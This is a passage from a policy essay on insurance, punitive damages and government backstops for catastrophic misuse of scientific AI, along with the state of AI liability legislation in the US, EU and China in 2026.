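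American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, and a $10 billion award would be 2,000 times actual damages of $5 million. The Court has sometimes taken potential harm into account, but the operator would still have a good argument that the award was unconstitutional.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that customer demand gives companies too little reason to invest in safety, and uses car insurance as its model. Car insurers lose money when their customers hit pedestrians, so the crash-testing institute they fund also rates how well cars avoid such crashes. An AI developer's insurer would have a similar interest in honest safety tests. But an insurer of scientific AI could not check its tests against thousands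 of real accidents, as car insurers can with crash ratings.

Insurability and deterrence also conflict. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure. If the punitive damages Weil proposes became law, insurers would probably exclude them or withdraw from the market. Even if insurers covered them, a $500 million policy would pay only 5% of a $10 billion award. Such awards would mainly deter companies rich enough to pay them themselves.

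### What the government would pay

In a separate 2024 paper, Trout proposed a government insurer for risks that private insurers cannot cover. Developers would have to take part and pay fees that rose with the risk they created. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding honest answers. In the 2025 article, Trout also mentions prediction markets as a way to set the fees, but accepts that they need considerable work and that a badly designed scheme would create severe moral hazard.

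Such a fee would work much like the government charge for dangerous research discussed earlier, and it would rest on equally uncertain estimates. The American precedent is discouraging because the fee that small reactors pay for federal indemnity does not depend on how safely they operate.

CSIS prefers that the government pay only after private funds are exhausted. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool pays the next tens of billions. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them, so that litigation does not hold up the programme for its first decade.

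The definition of "foundation model failure" would determine whether a backstop limited to such failures covers misuse. When a scientific AI system gives a correct answer to a criminal, the model has arguably worked as designed, so the backstop could exclude the case that matters most for a scientific AI licence.

The backstop would cost the federal government nothing if it never paid out, as CSIS says, but a promise of public money can make operators less careful even before anyone makes a claim. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which is free to insurers, has created moral hazard. They suggest that the government should demand something in return, such as security standards, disclosure or premiums.

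Another proposal is for the government to give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons. This could be the most useful form of public support for scientific AI, because no private evaluator could run the same tests and a score would help insurers compare operators without revealing the dangerous details.

Catastrophe bonds could replace some of the public money. Investors pay in advance, so they cannot default, but this makes the bonds expensive, and the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. A bond also needs a measurable event to trigger payment, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that AI has no accepted measure for such a trigger.

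### Objections and replies

Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing individual companies' risk apply to any insurance mandate. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the expertise is inside the industry. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the government to run its terrorism exercise for AI disasters as well. Neither reply shows that a premium would distinguish a careful operator from a slightly less careful one.

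The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey take almost the opposite view. CSIS reports that in May 2026 they called worries about AI's insurability "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialised market should develop as one did for cyberattacks. They may be right about ordinary claims. But the cyber market developed with low limits and many exclusions, and a similar market for AI would leave catastrophic misuse largely uninsured.

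A second objection is that a liability cap is a hidden subsidy. Supporters argue that a cap keeps premiums affordable. They can also point out that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, as Trout and colleagues note. However, no American accident has come near the cap, so the profit is little evidence of whether the fees covered the risk. If lawmakers wanted a cap, they could at least charge operators for it and withdraw it from those that broke safety rules.

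Some opponents fear that private regulation would displace public regulation and leave the government without its own expertise. Trout calls this concern warranted but gives examples of private and public regulation working together. The threat of government action can keep an industry's own rules strict, and insurers sometimes lobby to turn their standards into law, as they did with airbags. Another worry is that insurers would lobby to weaken liability. Trout cites a study of the tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. A single AI mutual would have more to gain from such lobbying than most of those insurers did, since all its customers would face the same law.

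The hardest objection is that money cannot repair some harms, such as deaths, and that a large enough disaster might leave no functioning court or insurer. Supporters can reply that the aim is prevention, and that operators would pay premiums and punitive damages before a catastrophe. But an insurer cannot lose more than its capital, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that bankrupts it from one that kills a hundred times as many people. For harm on that scale, a licence would have to forbid certain answers and require certain security measures, whatever the operator's insurance.

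### Where the law stands

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, and has refused to exempt AI companies from it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he again ruled out making the government a liability shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). A Price-Anderson cap on liability would be hard to reconcile with that position.

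A public backstop looks no easier to establish. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates it as the option with the most capacity to cover extreme losses but the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. In October, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar led a resolution against bailing out technology companies if an AI bubble bursts, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026). A financial bailout differs from compensating victims of an attack, but voters may see little difference if the money protects the same companies.

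Bills in Congress have concentrated on duties other than insurance or pooled liability. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verification organisation to check their safety every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In September, senators were discussing a legal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

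Two Democratic proposals followed on 7 October. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by third parties (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026)). Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework for catastrophic risks that gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills for January on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)).

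As reported, these proposals do not require operators to buy insurance. Of these, the CLAIM Act may still matter most to an insurance scheme, because victims of misuse are third parties, and a liability policy pays them little unless they can win in court. If Congress required insurance before clarifying liability, operators could buy policies that almost never paid for misuse.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, relies on outside evaluators and would let the government block a model if it could show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill's reported terms do not include an insurance requirement.

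Illinois and New York now require frontier developers to have outside audits, and Illinois requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a voluntary trial from July 2027. CSIS does not describe any of these laws as requiring insurance, but incident reports and audits would give insurers some of the evidence they lack.

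Verification can also weaken the case for insurance. A bill before Ohio's legislature would give a company that passed verification a legal presumption that it was not liable for the kind of harm covered. A claimant could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled its verifier or hidden a serious risk. A scientific AI operator that passed a mediocre check might then owe nothing for later misuse, and its insurer would have little reason to require a better one. California's SB 813 would create a similar safe harbour. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as companies once did with credit rating agencies. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would reduce the conflict of interest,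 but verifiers would still depend on their customers for income.

The European Union has no insurance requirement for AI developers. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation. The proposal did not require insurance but provided for a later review of whether it was needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving most claims to national law. CSIS sees no sign that attempts to revive it are gaining support.

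China, by contrast, is promoting AI insurance to encourage companies to adopt AI. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines for a national reserve system to support insurance in AI and other priority technologies. CSIS does not mention any duty on developers to insure against misuse.

A more specific rule might begin with biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* calls on biosecurity experts, insurers and lawyers to examine together how to prevent harm from AI in biology and who should be responsible for it. Federal select agent rules do not require laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens to carry insurance, so an insurance condition for AI operators would go further than the rules for the pathogens themselves.
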